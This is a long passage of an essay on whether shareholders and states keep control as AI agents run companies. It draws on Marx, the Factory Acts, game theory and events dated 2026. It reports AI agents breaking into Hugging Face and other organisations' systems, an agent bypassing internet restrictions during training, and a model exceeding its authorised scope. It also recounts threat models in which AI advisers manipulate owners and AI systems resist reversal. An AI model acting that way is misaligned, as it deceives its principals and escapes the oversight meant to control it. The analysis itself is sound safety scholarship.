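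All of these experiments put owners in an unusually strong position. The businesses were tiny, the owners were AI specialists who could read the agents' records, and nobody's livelihood depended on keeping the agents running. The results are good evidence about how agents make mistakes and interpret broad instructions, but poor evidence about whether shareholders could take back a large company that had relied on AI managers for ten years.

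### How much companies delegate

Companies were already delegating some work to AI agents in 2025. In a McKinsey survey of about 2,000 people that summer, 23 per cent said their organisation was expanding its use of AI agents in at least one part of the business, and another 39 per cent said it was experimenting with them. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that in 77 per cent of the business use it sampled from its programming interface, Claude was given a task to complete rather than working on it with the user. These shares have probably changed a good deal since, because agents have improved so much.

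Such figures measure how much work AI does, not how much authority it has. A company might use AI agents for all its customer service while its directors decide everything that matters to shareholders. Another might use only one AI system but have a board that defers to it on every investment. Both would count as using agents under McKinsey's question. Better evidence on owners' control would include how often boards reject an AI system's recommendations and whether they could run the company for a month without the system.

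### Advisers on the owner's side

Owners could use AI systems too. In the earlier example, investigating the company would have cost £10,000, so nobody did it. If an AI adviser could do the same work for £100, any shareholder with more than 0.02 per cent of the stock would gain by commissioning it. Advisers could also contact other shareholders and organise a vote, so managers might no longer count on the apathy that Means described. Aligned advisers would then give small owners more control than they have had since companies became large.

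Fund managers have started to use AI in this way. In January 2026, JPMorgan's asset management business said it would stop using outside firms for advice on how to vote its American shares and would use its own AI system instead. The system could help JPMorgan judge what company managers tell it. It does not give the people whose savings are in the funds any more say, unless JPMorgan also uses it to ask them what they want.

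Companies publish accounts every few months, while an AI manager might make thousands of decisions an hour, so shareholders would need a legal right to much fuller records for their advisers to analyse. They would also need advisers without the manager's faults, whereas Seymour Cash seems to have shared Claudius's. Buying the adviser from a different developer would help, but the adviser would also be an agent, and shareholders would have to take its loyalty partly on trust.

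A shareholder with good access and a loyal adviser could ask for more than a higher return. She might, for example, want the company to keep humans in its senior posts even if this reduced its profits. The adviser could tell her the cost and find other shareholders who agreed. Even if they won the vote, the company would still have to survive competition from rivals whose owners had not made similar demands.

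## Whether competition can disempower owners of obedient AI systems

Competition might force owners to hand over decisions they would rather keep, even if their AI systems do exactly what the owners tell them. The argument runs as follows:

1. AI systems come to make better and faster decisions than people about investments, suppliers and prices.
2. Human oversight then slows a company down, because managers need hours or weeks to review what a system decided in seconds.
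3. Companies that keep close oversight lose customers and investors to companies that give it up.
4. Every surviving company ends up delegating, whatever its owners wanted.
5. No owner can steer her own company any longer, and owners together cannot steer the economy.

The first part of this argument, that competition would make every company delegate its decisions to AI, resembles Marx's coercive laws of competition, with delegation in place of the twelve-hour day. But an owner can delegate without losing control. A taxi passenger chooses the destination without driving, and an owner could likewise leave every decision to an AI system that knows what she wants. Competition would limit what she could ask for, as it limited Marx's mill owner, but she could still spend her dividends as she liked.

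### Two stories of a slow loss of control

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a gradual failure in *What failure looks like* (2019). He argued that machine learning helps people most with goals they can measure over short periods, but these goals are often poor substitutes for what they care about. Wealth on paper, for example, is easier to measure than effective control over resources. In his scenario, investors would own shares in increasingly profitable corporations and sometimes try to use the profits to change the world. Eventually, their advisers would manipulate them into thinking they had succeeded when they had not.

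People would correct such failures at first, but the system would become too complex for human reasoning to fix. A state that tried to slow down would fall behind economically and militarily. Christiano called this "going out with a whimper". He thought people might never all agree that something had gone wrong, since they really would be getting richer for a while. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he argued that they could not eventually reverse the process. Once the world had delegated its work to 100 billion AI workers, people would have no other way to get it done, and the AI workers could stop anyone who tried to go back.

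Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, told a similar story about companies in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Software that advises managers becomes so good that they let it direct their staff, and companies that don't automate their decisions fall behind. The most automated companies begin to trade with one another and form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. They give their human workers generous retirement packages and sell people cheap goods. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it, and low prices make it hard to prove harm in court. By the time people are certain something is wrong, they cannot stop the companies, which gradually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that humans need.

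Critch retells the story with different details. In one version, companies automate engineering before management. In another, banks automate to keep up with the production web so that they don't lose its business. Both versions end as the original does because the pressure to produce is the same. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that it tends towards the same result whichever people or companies carry out the steps. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant, in which the people at the front change and anyone who wanders off catches up. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, says roles in a market explain such outcomes better than the behaviour of particular firms. If so, reforming one company would achieve little, and people would have to reduce the competitive pressure on all of them.

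In both stories, however, the AI systems fail to do what their owners want. Christiano's describes what he expects if people fail to make AI systems try to do what their operators intend. Critch's companies pursue opaque objectives left over from their training. In a reply to Critch, Christiano asked why a company aligned with its shareholders would aim at maximum production. Such a company could automate fully, trade with the others and be just as efficient, then use its resources to benefit its shareholders. The two stories therefore give owners a reason to worry about disobedient AI systems, but not about obedient ones.

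### A game between two companies

In a simple game theory example, the owners of two companies decide each year whether to keep human oversight or delegate everything to obedient AI systems. The illustrative figures below combine an owner's profit with the value she places on having a say in what her company does.

| | Company B keeps oversight | Company B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Company A keeps oversight | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 4, B gets 14 |
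| Company A delegates | A gets 14, B gets 4 | A gets 7, B gets 7 |

If only one of two competing companies delegates decisions to AI, it takes customers from its slower rival, which more than makes up for its owner's loss of control. If both delegate, neither gains customers from the other, and both owners have lost control.

Suppose the owners choose only once. If B keeps oversight, A's owner gets 14 by delegating and 10 by keeping oversight. If B delegates, she gets 7 by delegating and 4 by keeping oversight. She therefore does better by delegating in either case. B's owner reasons the same way, so both delegate and get 7, although both would have got 10 by keeping oversight. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off, and it arises here without either owner making a mistake or either AI system disobeying.

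The result can change if the companies face each other every year. Suppose each owner keeps oversight until the other delegates, and then delegates in every later year. Let *w* be the value to an owner today of one unit she will receive next year. If both keep oversight, each owner's total is 10 + 10*w* + 10*w*² + ... = 10 / (1 − *w*). If one owner delegates now, she gets 14 this year and 7 in every later year, which is worth 14 + 7*w* / (1 − *w*). Keeping oversight is at least as good when *w* is 4/7 (about 0.57) or more, because the 3 she would lose in every later year is then worth at least as much as the 4 she would gain this year.

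At an interest rate of 5 per cent, *w* is about 0.95, so an ordinarily patient owner would cooperate. But *w* also has to reflect the chance that the game will continue. If she put that chance at 60 per cent each year, with the same interest rate, she would be exactly at the threshold. An owner who expected a single AI company to dominate the market within months would have little to fear from retaliation.

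Her rival also has to survive long enough to retaliate. If a year at 4 would bankrupt it, she could delegate alone and collect 14 every year from then on, so cooperating wouldn't be worthwhile however patient she was. If delegation can't be undone, the threat to delegate for ever is easy to believe, but one false alarm would end cooperation permanently.

Cooperation is harder with many companies. Suppose a company has ten rivals and could take 2 from each by being the only one to delegate, for a total of 30 in the first year. If everyone else then delegated and it got 7 a year, its owner would cooperate only if *w* were at least 20/23, or about 0.87.

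Secrecy has a similar effect. From outside, a company whose managers approve every recommendation from an AI system looks much like one whose managers consider each carefully. If an owner in the two-company game could delegate secretly for two years before her rival responded, *w* would have to be at least 0.76. If she could do so for five years, it would have to be at least 0.89. She would struggle to keep the secret that long with only one rival, whose result would drop from 10 to 4. But if she had ten rivals and each lost only a little, they might attribute the loss to a bad year.

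The trap also depends on both owners being worse off when both delegate. If they got 12 each instead of 7, delegating would still be the best choice for each, and neither would regret it. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson argues that handing decisions to aligned AI systems could give people more effective control, because the systems would be more competent and less selfish than human decision-makers, and that refusing to do so could be a grave mistake. He may well be right for an owner who wants her company to achieve something and doesn't care who runs it. A payoff of 7 fits an owner who values having humans in charge, or who wants something that competition between AI-run companies would rule out.

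### Whether a small elite could stay in power

Davidson's main objection to the disempowerment argument is a dilemma. If AI systems are misaligned, the danger is largely the familiar one of AI systems working against people. If they are aligned, the people they obey should stay in power. Davidson accepts that most citizens could lose influence once states and companies no longer needed their work. But he thinks this would concentrate power among the owners, executives and officials at the top, and sees little reason why they would lose it too.

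He thinks that dozens of people control the leading AI companies and the governments of the United States and China. Truthful AI advisers could warn them if they were about to lose power through competition. He expects cooperation to be stable because they would deal with one another repeatedly, as it is in the two-company game when the owners are patient enough. Governments could regulate the companies, and AI systems could help leaders reach agreements. If all this failed, a leader might wait in a bunker while her AI systems competed for her, then control whatever they had won.

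Davidson grants that everyone might be disempowered even if people solved alignment. He guesses that this is about a tenth as likely as either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He based the guess on a couple of days' thought and called his notes very rough, so it mainly shows which risks he considers more likely.

Ordinary owners, such as people who hold index funds, are not among the dozens of people he has in mind, and by his own account they would lose power to that group.

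In a middle case between obedience and rebellion, AI systems don't seek power but don't fully serve their owners either. Davidson thinks disempowerment is most distinct from other risks in this case, but he doubts that the case would last, because people would have millions of AI systems researching alignment at more than a hundred times human speed. These systems would improve their successors if they were mostly well aligned. If they were badly misaligned, they would obstruct the work, which is the familiar danger of rebellion. He admits that the middle case could persist if alignment became harder as AI systems grew more capable.

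Others disagree about what to expect by default. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz says that people would voluntarily give AI systems more and more power even if developers had aligned each system to its user and developer. He expects this to happen unless something more dramatic goes wrong first.

### How a well-informed elite might still fail

Davidson also makes the best case he can for the view he rejects. He imagines that developers know how to build truthful AI systems, but customers prefer systems that flatter them and praise their political side, so companies sell those. Governments choose systems that justify their own competitive policies. AI companies don't like to admit that their products mislead people, so even their owners and employees stop using truthful systems, and nobody gets the warning that Davidson's objection depends on.

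In this story, a few people still insist on the truth and keep their share of wealth, which is less than 1 per cent of the total. If people vote on how to use the resources of space, this minority is outvoted. Davidson found the story more convincing than he had expected. He still doubts it, because AI systems will have to be truthful wherever people can check them, and that truthfulness may carry over to other subjects. Employees would also have strong reasons to want honest advice and could run truthful models inside the company.

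Davidson considers why the elite might fail to coordinate in a world of slightly misaligned AI systems, and several of the reasons also apply to obedient systems. The elite could include hundreds of senior staff, officials and owners instead of dozens. They might have less reason to act because they don't expect to die or become poor. They might also be unable to check one another's promises. Suppose one country's AI system has to inspect the training data and code of another country's system to verify it. The second country refuses because the inspecting system, which nobody has verified either, might pass on its secrets. This is the problem of hidden delegation in the two-company game, and better AI would not automatically solve it.

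In a reply to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, one defender of the disempowerment argument suggested that a leader might knowingly accept a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting her AI systems do as they pleased afterwards with whatever she had controlled. If enough people took such deals, others would have to take them too to keep up. In terms of the game, these leaders give no weight to what happens after their century.

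The same commenter said that even people who want to cooperate may disagree about how to divide the gains. In the two-company game, each side gets 10, which looks fair because the companies are identical. But a company with a two-year lead in AI would want more than an equal share in return for slowing down, and its rivals might choose to race rather than accept a smaller share.

Jan Kulveit, the lead author of the 2025 paper, questioned whether dozens of people control states and large companies even now. He thinks the person nominally in charge is often more like a servant of the institution. His example is Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, whose predecessors collected customs duties from about the thirteenth century. The king once had a good deal of say in the duties and could spend the money, but now he has almost no say. Kulveit expects AI systems in such institutions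 to be aligned to the institution rather than to any person in it.

Davidson asked why the people at the top would not notice this and change the systems' goals. Another commenter objected that English kings did not lose their power quietly. Parliament's side executed Charles I, and James II lost his throne when he tried to defy Parliament. Such a violent struggle looks more like a takeover than a gradual drift.

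An AI system that was loyal to a company rather than its shareholders might still treat the shareholders well. Courts expect for-profit companies to serve their shareholders' financial interests, so a system that pursued this purpose would keep paying dividends. It would have less reason to listen to a shareholder who wanted something else. The risk Kulveit describes is therefore much greater for an owner's control than for her income.

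### Copying whatever works

Owners might not need to coordinate if each could do whatever her competitors did. Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption is that people with aligned AI systems can copy any strategy that misaligned systems use to gain influence. The name comes from an argument in game theory. In noughts and crosses, the second player cannot have a winning strategy, because the first player could copy it and win sooner. Under Christiano's assumption, if misaligned systems held 1 per cent of the world's resources and humans held 99 per cent, humans could do the same things on 99 times the scale and keep roughly 99 per cent of the influence.

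AI systems could still gain influence if they cared more about the future than humans did. If they used all their resources to influence it and humans used only a tenth of theirs, the AI systems would have about 9 per cent of the influence instead of 1 per cent. Christiano regards this as a one-time loss for humans rather than the start of a continuing decline. That seems right if the two sides differ only in how they use a given stock of resources. If AI systems also saved more of their income than humans every year, the human share would keep falling.

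If the strategy-stealing assumption holds, people are safe in proportion to what they own. A shareholder with a loyal AI adviser can move her money as fast as anyone else, but a worker with no savings has no resources to copy anyone's strategy with. Owners would therefore be safer than almost everyone else, as one would expect from class analysis.

In online discussion of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, critics argued that it hardly matters whether humans or AI systems make a company's decisions as long as shareholders can spend the profits. Shareholders and directors would vote to keep their power, so the critics did not see how all of them could lose it to something nonhuman. One critic said that shareholders could probably fund art, or fill the world with happy lizards, if they wanted to.

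A defender of the paper answered with a simple model. Two groups use AI systems to become as powerful as they can, but one requires that its humans stay in charge. Only the group that is more powerful at the end of the week survives. The defender predicted that the group without this requirement would win and that its humans would no longer be in power. The main critic asked why only one group should survive, and suggested that keeping humans in charge might be a one-time disadvantage.

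Over time, a continuing cost sets a company back much more than a one-time cost. Suppose two companies start at the same size. If one gives up 10 per cent of its value once and then grows as fast as its rival, it stays at 90 per cent of the rival's size. If it instead grows at 9 per cent a year while the rival grows at 10, it falls to half the rival's size after about 76 years, and the gap keeps widening. Obedient AI systems would probably make the continuing cost small for an owner who only wants the profits to reach her. The cost would be higher for an owner who wants humans to approve each decision, because every approval would add to it.

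Strategy-stealing also requires that people can survive while their AI systems compete. Humans need food, clean air and protection from engineered diseases, and AI systems do not. In Critch's story, people die because companies exhaust things that only people need. An owner whose AI systems had done as well as anyone else's would still die if the air became unbreathable, unless she could pay for shelter.

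### Owners who want conflicting things

An AI system can obey an owner and still leave her with a result she hates, because people often want things that conflict. An owner may want her company to remain under human control in twenty years, but also want high returns this year and dislike hearing that she is taking risks. An AI adviser cannot satisfy all these wishes, and if it follows the ones she expresses most often, it may help her lose control of the company.

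The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes calls the underlying problem the conservation of wisdom. An AI system that gives people what they want won't supply wisdom they lack. When a decision has both good and bad effects, the system can change what a person prefers by drawing attention to the good effects or the bad ones. Developers could build systems that favour the preferences people would endorse after careful thought. But a system that changes an owner's mind for her own good partly controls her, and developers would have to decide in advance which of her preferences should count.

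Competition helps to answer the objection that aligned AI systems would warn their owners. Political leaders can already get good advice, yet they regularly appoint bad advisers. An owner who ignored good advice would lose some influence, while owners who listened could keep theirs. But if half the decision-makers let their AI systems negotiate an end to a race and the other half refused, the race would continue, and those who had listened would still have to compete.

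### People who resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out social conflict. He says they describe feedback that makes disempowerment worse but not feedback that would slow it. People interpret new technology and organise for or against it, and countries with different institutions adopt it at different speeds. He expects some societies to divide between "AI-loyalists", whose living depends on AI companies, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or autonomy.

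He also argues that the expectation of very advanced AI could change society before the technology arrives. He would call it a "social singularity" if people took the prospect seriously enough to redirect AI development. If many people believed a prediction of disempowerment, they might therefore prevent it from coming true.

Jedlička is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and expect the companies' growing influence over politics and culture to hinder this. But his criticism applies to the two-company game, where nobody outside the companies can affect the result. If strikes, boycotts or taxes reduced the payoff of any company that delegated by more than 4, each owner would do better to keep oversight whatever the other did, so the owners would not need to trust each other.

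The historical evidence for this idea is mixed. Jedlička mentions the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in England in 1811 and 1812, and the farm workers who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. He concedes that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived. He thinks skilled professionals who lose their jobs to AI may be better at organising, but he does not claim to know who would win.

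Jedlička considers the possibility of a revolution against AI companies and the political powers behind them. If one succeeded, owners could also lose, because the new government might keep humans in charge of production by taking the companies away from their shareholders.

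## Whether companies and states can hold back

Even if rivals would ruin an owner who stopped alone, a law that made everyone stop together might allow her to stop. Marx named owners who asked for such a law, and in 2026 some of the people running AI companies asked for one too. Whether a government passes it depends partly on what the government needs from owners and on what rival governments are doing.

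### Potters who asked for a law

In early 1863, 26 firms with large potteries in Staffordshire, including Josiah Wedgwood and Sons, petitioned for a law to limit working hours, especially for children. They said they deplored the evils of their trade but could not end them "by any scheme of agreement between the manufacturers". Marx cites the petition in a footnote as evidence that competition compels capitalists whatever their intentions.

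Some owners had tried to hold back alone. Cooksley, a Bristol firm that made nails and chains, adopted the rules of the Factory Acts before the law required it to. Its boys then went to work for neighbouring firms after six in the evening. The firm's motives were partly self-interested, since it complained that this used up strength "of which we ought to have the full benefit". J. Simpson, who made paper boxes in London, told a government commission that he felt restless at night after closing, in case others were working later and taking his orders. He said he would sign any petition for a law.

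Private agreements did not solve the problem either. In 1871, when cotton was expensive, mill owners in Blackburn agreed to run their mills for shorter hours for a fixed period. The wealthier ones, who both spun yarn and wove cloth, took advantage of the drop in output to expand at the expense of the small employers. The small employers then urged their own workers to campaign for a nine-hour day and promised to help pay for it.

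A law can impose the restraint that these owners could not achieve on their own, because a large enough penalty removes the incentive to defect, as it would in the delegation game.

Parliament brought the potteries under the Factory Acts in 1864. The manufacturers had protested that their work could not stop at fixed times, but Marx reports that every "impossibility" vanished within sixteen months. They began to press the water out of liquid clay instead of evaporating it, and built drying stoves that used less fuel. The cost of earthenware did not rise, and exports in 1865 were £138,628 above the average of the previous three years. No potter had dared to go first, but the change cost the trade very little once everyone had to make it. Even when competition does prevent owners from acting alone, they can overestimate how much they would lose by acting together.

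The Factory Acts hurt small owners more than large ones. Shorter hours required more machinery and larger buildings, which small masters often could not afford, and Marx thought the Acts hastened the concentration of capital. English doctors agreed that each worker needed at least 500 cubic feet of air, but Parliament did not make this compulsory. Marx says that requiring it would have put thousands of small employers out of business at once. When large owners ask for regulation, they may sincerely want to stop doing something harmful, but may also expect the rules to hurt their smaller rivals more.

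### How the Factory Acts came to bind

Parliament passed five labour laws between 1802 and 1833 but voted no money to enforce them, and employers ignored them. The Factory Act of 1833 limited children under 13 in textile mills to eight hours a day and those under 18 to twelve, and it created inspectors. Many owners evaded it by moving children in and out of work throughout a fifteen-hour day, so that no inspector could add up their hours. By 1844 some owners who had obeyed the law were petitioning Parliament about competitors who had not.

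In 1847 Parliament limited women and young people to ten hours of work a day, and from 1848 many owners openly defied the law. The magistrates who heard the cases were often mill owners themselves. One of them, a Stockport cotton spinner called Eskrigge, had asked an inspector to approve a scheme of shifting hours, and the inspector had refused. Eskrigge later tried another spinner for using the same scheme, acquitted him, and then introduced the scheme in his own mill. Leonard Horner, the inspector for Lancashire, brought ten prosecutions, and the magistrates supported him in only one.

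In February 1850 a high court ruled that the wording of an earlier Act made the restriction meaningless. Workers held threatening meetings across Lancashire and Yorkshire. Inspectors warned the government that class hostility had become dangerous, and some owners complained that the law differed from one parish to the next. That August, Parliament raised the limit to ten and a half hours on weekdays but closed the loophole. The revolt had lasted about two years, and the limit held from then on, with a few exceptions.

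Workers and landowners helped bring this about. Factory workers had campaigned for the ten-hour day for years, and Conservative landowners voted for it partly to take revenge on the manufacturers, who had just helped to abolish the Corn Laws, the tariffs that kept up grain prices and therefore rents. The textile industries under the law grew rapidly between 1853 and 1860, and factory owners who had resisted it began to boast of the contrast with trades where hours were still unlimited. A fully automated company has no workers who could strike, so this history gives less reason for hope about AI than the petition alone does.

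Parliament also had no power over foreign mills. Some owners defended evading the law as the only way to preserve Britain's industrial supremacy. But an inspector reported in 1855 that factory workers in Prussia worked at least ten hours a week longer than their English competitors, and English mills still prospered. Britain was able to shorten hours while Prussia did not, probably because Britain was well ahead and shorter hours reduced its output only a little.

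### Why governments serve owners without taking orders

The *Manifesto*'s description of the state as a committee of the bourgeoisie suggests that owners tell governments what to do. Marxists call this view instrumentalism, because it treats the state as an instrument of a class. This view does not easily explain why a government run by owners would fine them for breaking the Factory Acts.

The American sociologist Fred Block offered an alternative in a 1977 essay, which Jacobin reprinted as *The Ruling Class Does Not Rule*. He argued that capitalists understand their own businesses but seldom know, or agree on, what capitalism as a whole needs. The people who run the state, whom he called state managers, have to think about this more because they lose power if the social order breaks down. He mentioned Marx's account of Louis Bonaparte's 1851 coup in France. Many businessmen supported the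 coup, even though it was directed against their own representatives in parliament, because they wanted to make money without the trouble of ruling.

Block argues that state managers still tend to serve owners because the managers depend on owners' investment. If owners invest less, tax revenue falls, unemployment rises and voters turn against the government. Owners therefore have a veto over policy without having to coordinate, so Block's theory is compatible with Cordelli's claim that investors are not a collective agent. Block treats lobbying, donations and personal contacts as secondary.

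The veto works through business confidence, which is investors' overall judgment of how stable a country is and how likely its government is to raise taxes or interfere with them. Each investor thinks only of profit, so confidence can fall in response to a measure that would help owners in the long run, or one that many of them privately want. A law to slow down AI development might frighten investors even if most AI companies would welcome it. Owners can use the veto to block a policy but not to ask for one, so those who want a law have to petition for it, as the potters did.

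Block thinks reforms come out of a three-way conflict. Workers demand protection, state managers look for a way to restore order and growth, and investors limit what the managers can do. None of them designs the result. The Factory Act of 1850 fits this description well. Block also thinks investors are much less able to block government policy during wars and depressions, when governments rely less on business confidence to keep the economy going. If governments came to see AI as something like a war, they might be freer to overrule AI companies, though they might use that freedom to speed up AI development.

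### A tax that investors would tolerate

Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988), in *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*, tested the claim that every government under capitalism must respect the essential interests of owners. They regarded this as the only distinctive claim of Marxist political theory, but found it false once a policy was in place. With suitable taxes and transfers, almost any division of consumption between owners and wage earners is compatible with continued private investment. But a policy that doesn't reduce investment once it is in force can still do so while owners are waiting for it to take effect.

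Both results can be true if, for example, a tax applies to profits that owners spend but not to profits they reinvest. Suppose an owner has £100 of profit and can earn 10 per cent by investing it for a year. The table compares what she gives up now with what she can spend next year.

| | Spending given up now | Spending gained next year | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | £100 | £110 | 10% |
| 50% tax announced, starting next year | £100 | £55 | −45% |
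| 50% tax already in force | £50 | £55 | 10% |

If the tax is already in force, the owner could spend only £50 of her £100 anyway, so investing still earns her 10 per cent. If the tax starts next year, she does better to spend everything now. Even a permanent tax of 95 per cent would leave her return unchanged, since she would give up £5 of spending now for £5.50 later. Under such a tax, she would still legally own her capital and might still choose her investments, but she would have lost nearly all the income she could spend.

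This example assumes that she cannot escape the tax by moving herself or her money abroad. Trammell and Patel expect capital to move between countries more easily after automation, which would restore some of the investors' veto.

Unlike a tax of this kind, a limit on AI development prevents an investment instead of dividing its proceeds, so the model does not show that a government could impose a limit without losing investment. The model's result about waiting still applies, but in a different form. Parliament usually gave a trade between six and eighteen months to prepare for a Factory Act. An AI company that knew a limit would begin in eighteen months might spend that time training the largest model it could.

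Both theories were about governments that depend on human investors. If AI systems made most investment decisions, a government would have to keep those systems investing instead. Owners could still receive the profits, but politicians would have much less reason to care what the owners thought.

### What AI would change for citizens and for rulers

Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits instead of its citizens' taxes to a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue. Such a state can buy the loyalty of its elite and its army, and citizens who pay no tax have less of a claim to be represented. If the government also paid everyone an income, it would gain leverage over them.

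The second concern Kulveit and colleagues raise is that automating the police and armed forces would remove two checks on how governments treat people. A government that recruits its soldiers from the population cannot treat people too badly, because the soldiers might overthrow it or stand aside while others did. Individual soldiers and officers can also refuse orders. AI surveillance could also let a government break up protests before they grew. Kulveit and colleagues add that if AI systems wrote and interpreted the law, people might no longer be able to understand it or use it to defend themselves.

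These arguments mostly show that citizens would lose power, not that rulers would. One reason *Gradual Disempowerment* gives for governments to adopt AI is that AI officials, if successfully controlled, would not take bribes, build their own following or disobey orders on grounds of conscience. A president with a loyal automated army would also have less to fear from both generals and crowds. Both changes would concentrate power in the hands of rulers.

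Owners of capital would matter more to the government as taxpayers, because they would receive the profits. But property law also relies on officials, judges and soldiers who might refuse to help with an unlawful confiscation. If AI replaced these people, owners would lose that protection along with everyone else.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument that rulers could lose power too is based on rivalry between states. They expect countries that rely on humans for defence, economic development or regulation to fall behind countries that give more power to AI systems. Politicians might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. High-level decisions could then become "disconnected from citizens and even politicians". They say little about how politicians would go from taking advice to losing control. A minister who relies on AI for every draft can still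 decide what the law should achieve, unless she can no longer tell whether the draft would achieve it.

Rivalry between states is harder to restrain than rivalry between companies, because no parliament has authority over states. Kulveit and colleagues suggest laws that require human oversight or restrict what AI systems may own, but they expect these to be stopgaps. The more value a limit sacrifices, the more reason companies have to evade it, and a country that accepted the cost alone might be overtaken by one that did not. The history of the Factory Acts supports their concern about evasion but is more encouraging about countries acting alone, though restrictions on AI might cost a country far more than a shorter working day cost Britain.

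### If the state takes the companies

A state strong enough to restrain AI companies might also be strong enough to confiscate them. At present, a government that seizes a company risks losing the managers and engineers who know how to run it, and it frightens other investors. Neither risk would matter as much in an automated economy. The AI systems could keep working after the seizure, and a government that owned most of industry would no longer depend on investors' confidence. If Block is right about where owners' power comes from, owners would lose that power once the state could invest without them.

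The economist Anthony de Jasay argues in *The State as Class*, part of his book *The State* (1985), that when a state ends up owning all the capital, the ruling class is the state itself, not its officials. He adapts Marx's description of the capitalist and calls such a state "armed force and capital endowed with consciousness and a will".

De Jasay rejects the theory that managers rule. In his view, an owner who can dismiss her manager has only delegated control, but she loses control if she cannot remove the manager. Scattered shareholders find it hard to organise a manager's removal. A state that owned everything would not have this difficulty, because it would be a single owner.

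By this reasoning, AI managers would have less independence under a state than under shareholders. Private owners would have lost their title, income, share and control, and their influence over the rules would not have protected them. But the state's leaders would remain in charge as long as they could replace the AI systems. The disempowerment argument casts doubt on whether they could, because the auditors, police and replacement managers a government needed to dismiss an AI system might themselves be AI systems with the same faults.

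Owners who saw confiscation coming would struggle to resist it together. De Jasay remarks that freedom may be worth far more to a despot's subjects than it would cost to bribe the palace guard, but nobody will pay the bribe unless he can recover the money from the people he frees. Shareholders would have the same problem. The founder of a large AI company would have more reason to pay for a defence. He could also threaten to leave the country, but he could not take the data centres with him.

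Confiscation would also be hard to reverse. De Jasay cites Trotsky's observation that Soviet officials had to protect state ownership because it was the source of their power. Officials in charge of confiscated AI companies would have the same reason to keep them state-owned.

### What companies did in 2026

Anthropic, which develops Claude, had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that pledge in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic was in effect making the potters' argument that a company cannot stop while its rivals carry on. The statement does not prove that competition left it no choice, since owners have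 often said an option was impossible when it was only costly.

OpenAI's behaviour the following summer seems to point the other way. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of hacking skills. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and, according to its own account in *Path to Astra* (2026), held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Six days later, it began releasing a new model, GPT-6 Astra.

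On 20 September another agent got past restrictions on its internet access during training. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reported a much broader pause, covering all other training of OpenAI's most capable models, as well as testing and running them with access to tools. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) then reported that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

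OpenAI did this while its rivals were bringing out new models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced a new flagship model on 30 September. So competition does not force a company to release every model as soon as it can. But a model that exceeds its authority is a defective product, and its maker may have to pay for the damage it does, so an owner who cared only about profit might also have withheld it. The pauses are evidence against the idea that companies race regardless of the consequences, but they are consistent with Marx's claim that companies do what profit requires.

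Anthropic also held some work back after dropping its pledge. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused the riskier parts of its training for several weeks. It did so after its models broke into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests.

### What companies asked for and what governments gave

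In September 2026, leading AI companies came close to repeating the potters' petition. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September. Three days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

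ANI (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, reported that Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Musk, who owns a rival AI company, wrote "Dario is right". Anthropic and OpenAI thus immediately promised the step that would weaken them least against their rivals, and left the pace of development for later agreement. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model on its own. A single large company staying out can make the others doubt an agreement.

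The US government agreed to a voluntary accord with six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) instead of passing a binding law. President Trump and the companies signed it on 29 September. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, but no court can enforce it. The Associated Press (2026), in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, reported that Trump refused to slow the industry down. The accord resembles the labour laws that Parliament passed before 1833 without paying anyone to enforce them, though those were legally binding.

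This episode is hard to explain if owners give governments their orders, since some of the most powerful owners and executives in the country had asked for restraint. Block's theory explains it better. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to spend about $725 billion on capital investment in 2026, much of it on AI, and a president has good reason not to disturb investment on that scale. Rivalry with China would explain his refusal equally well, and his actions in September don't show which mattered more to him.

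After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the American government announced a regular dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, with the next exchange due by November, as Axios (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Neither measure limits what either country may build. The incident channel could make limits easier to agree on later, because each government would get some practice in telling the other about its failures.

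### When a pause shows that a company is free to stop

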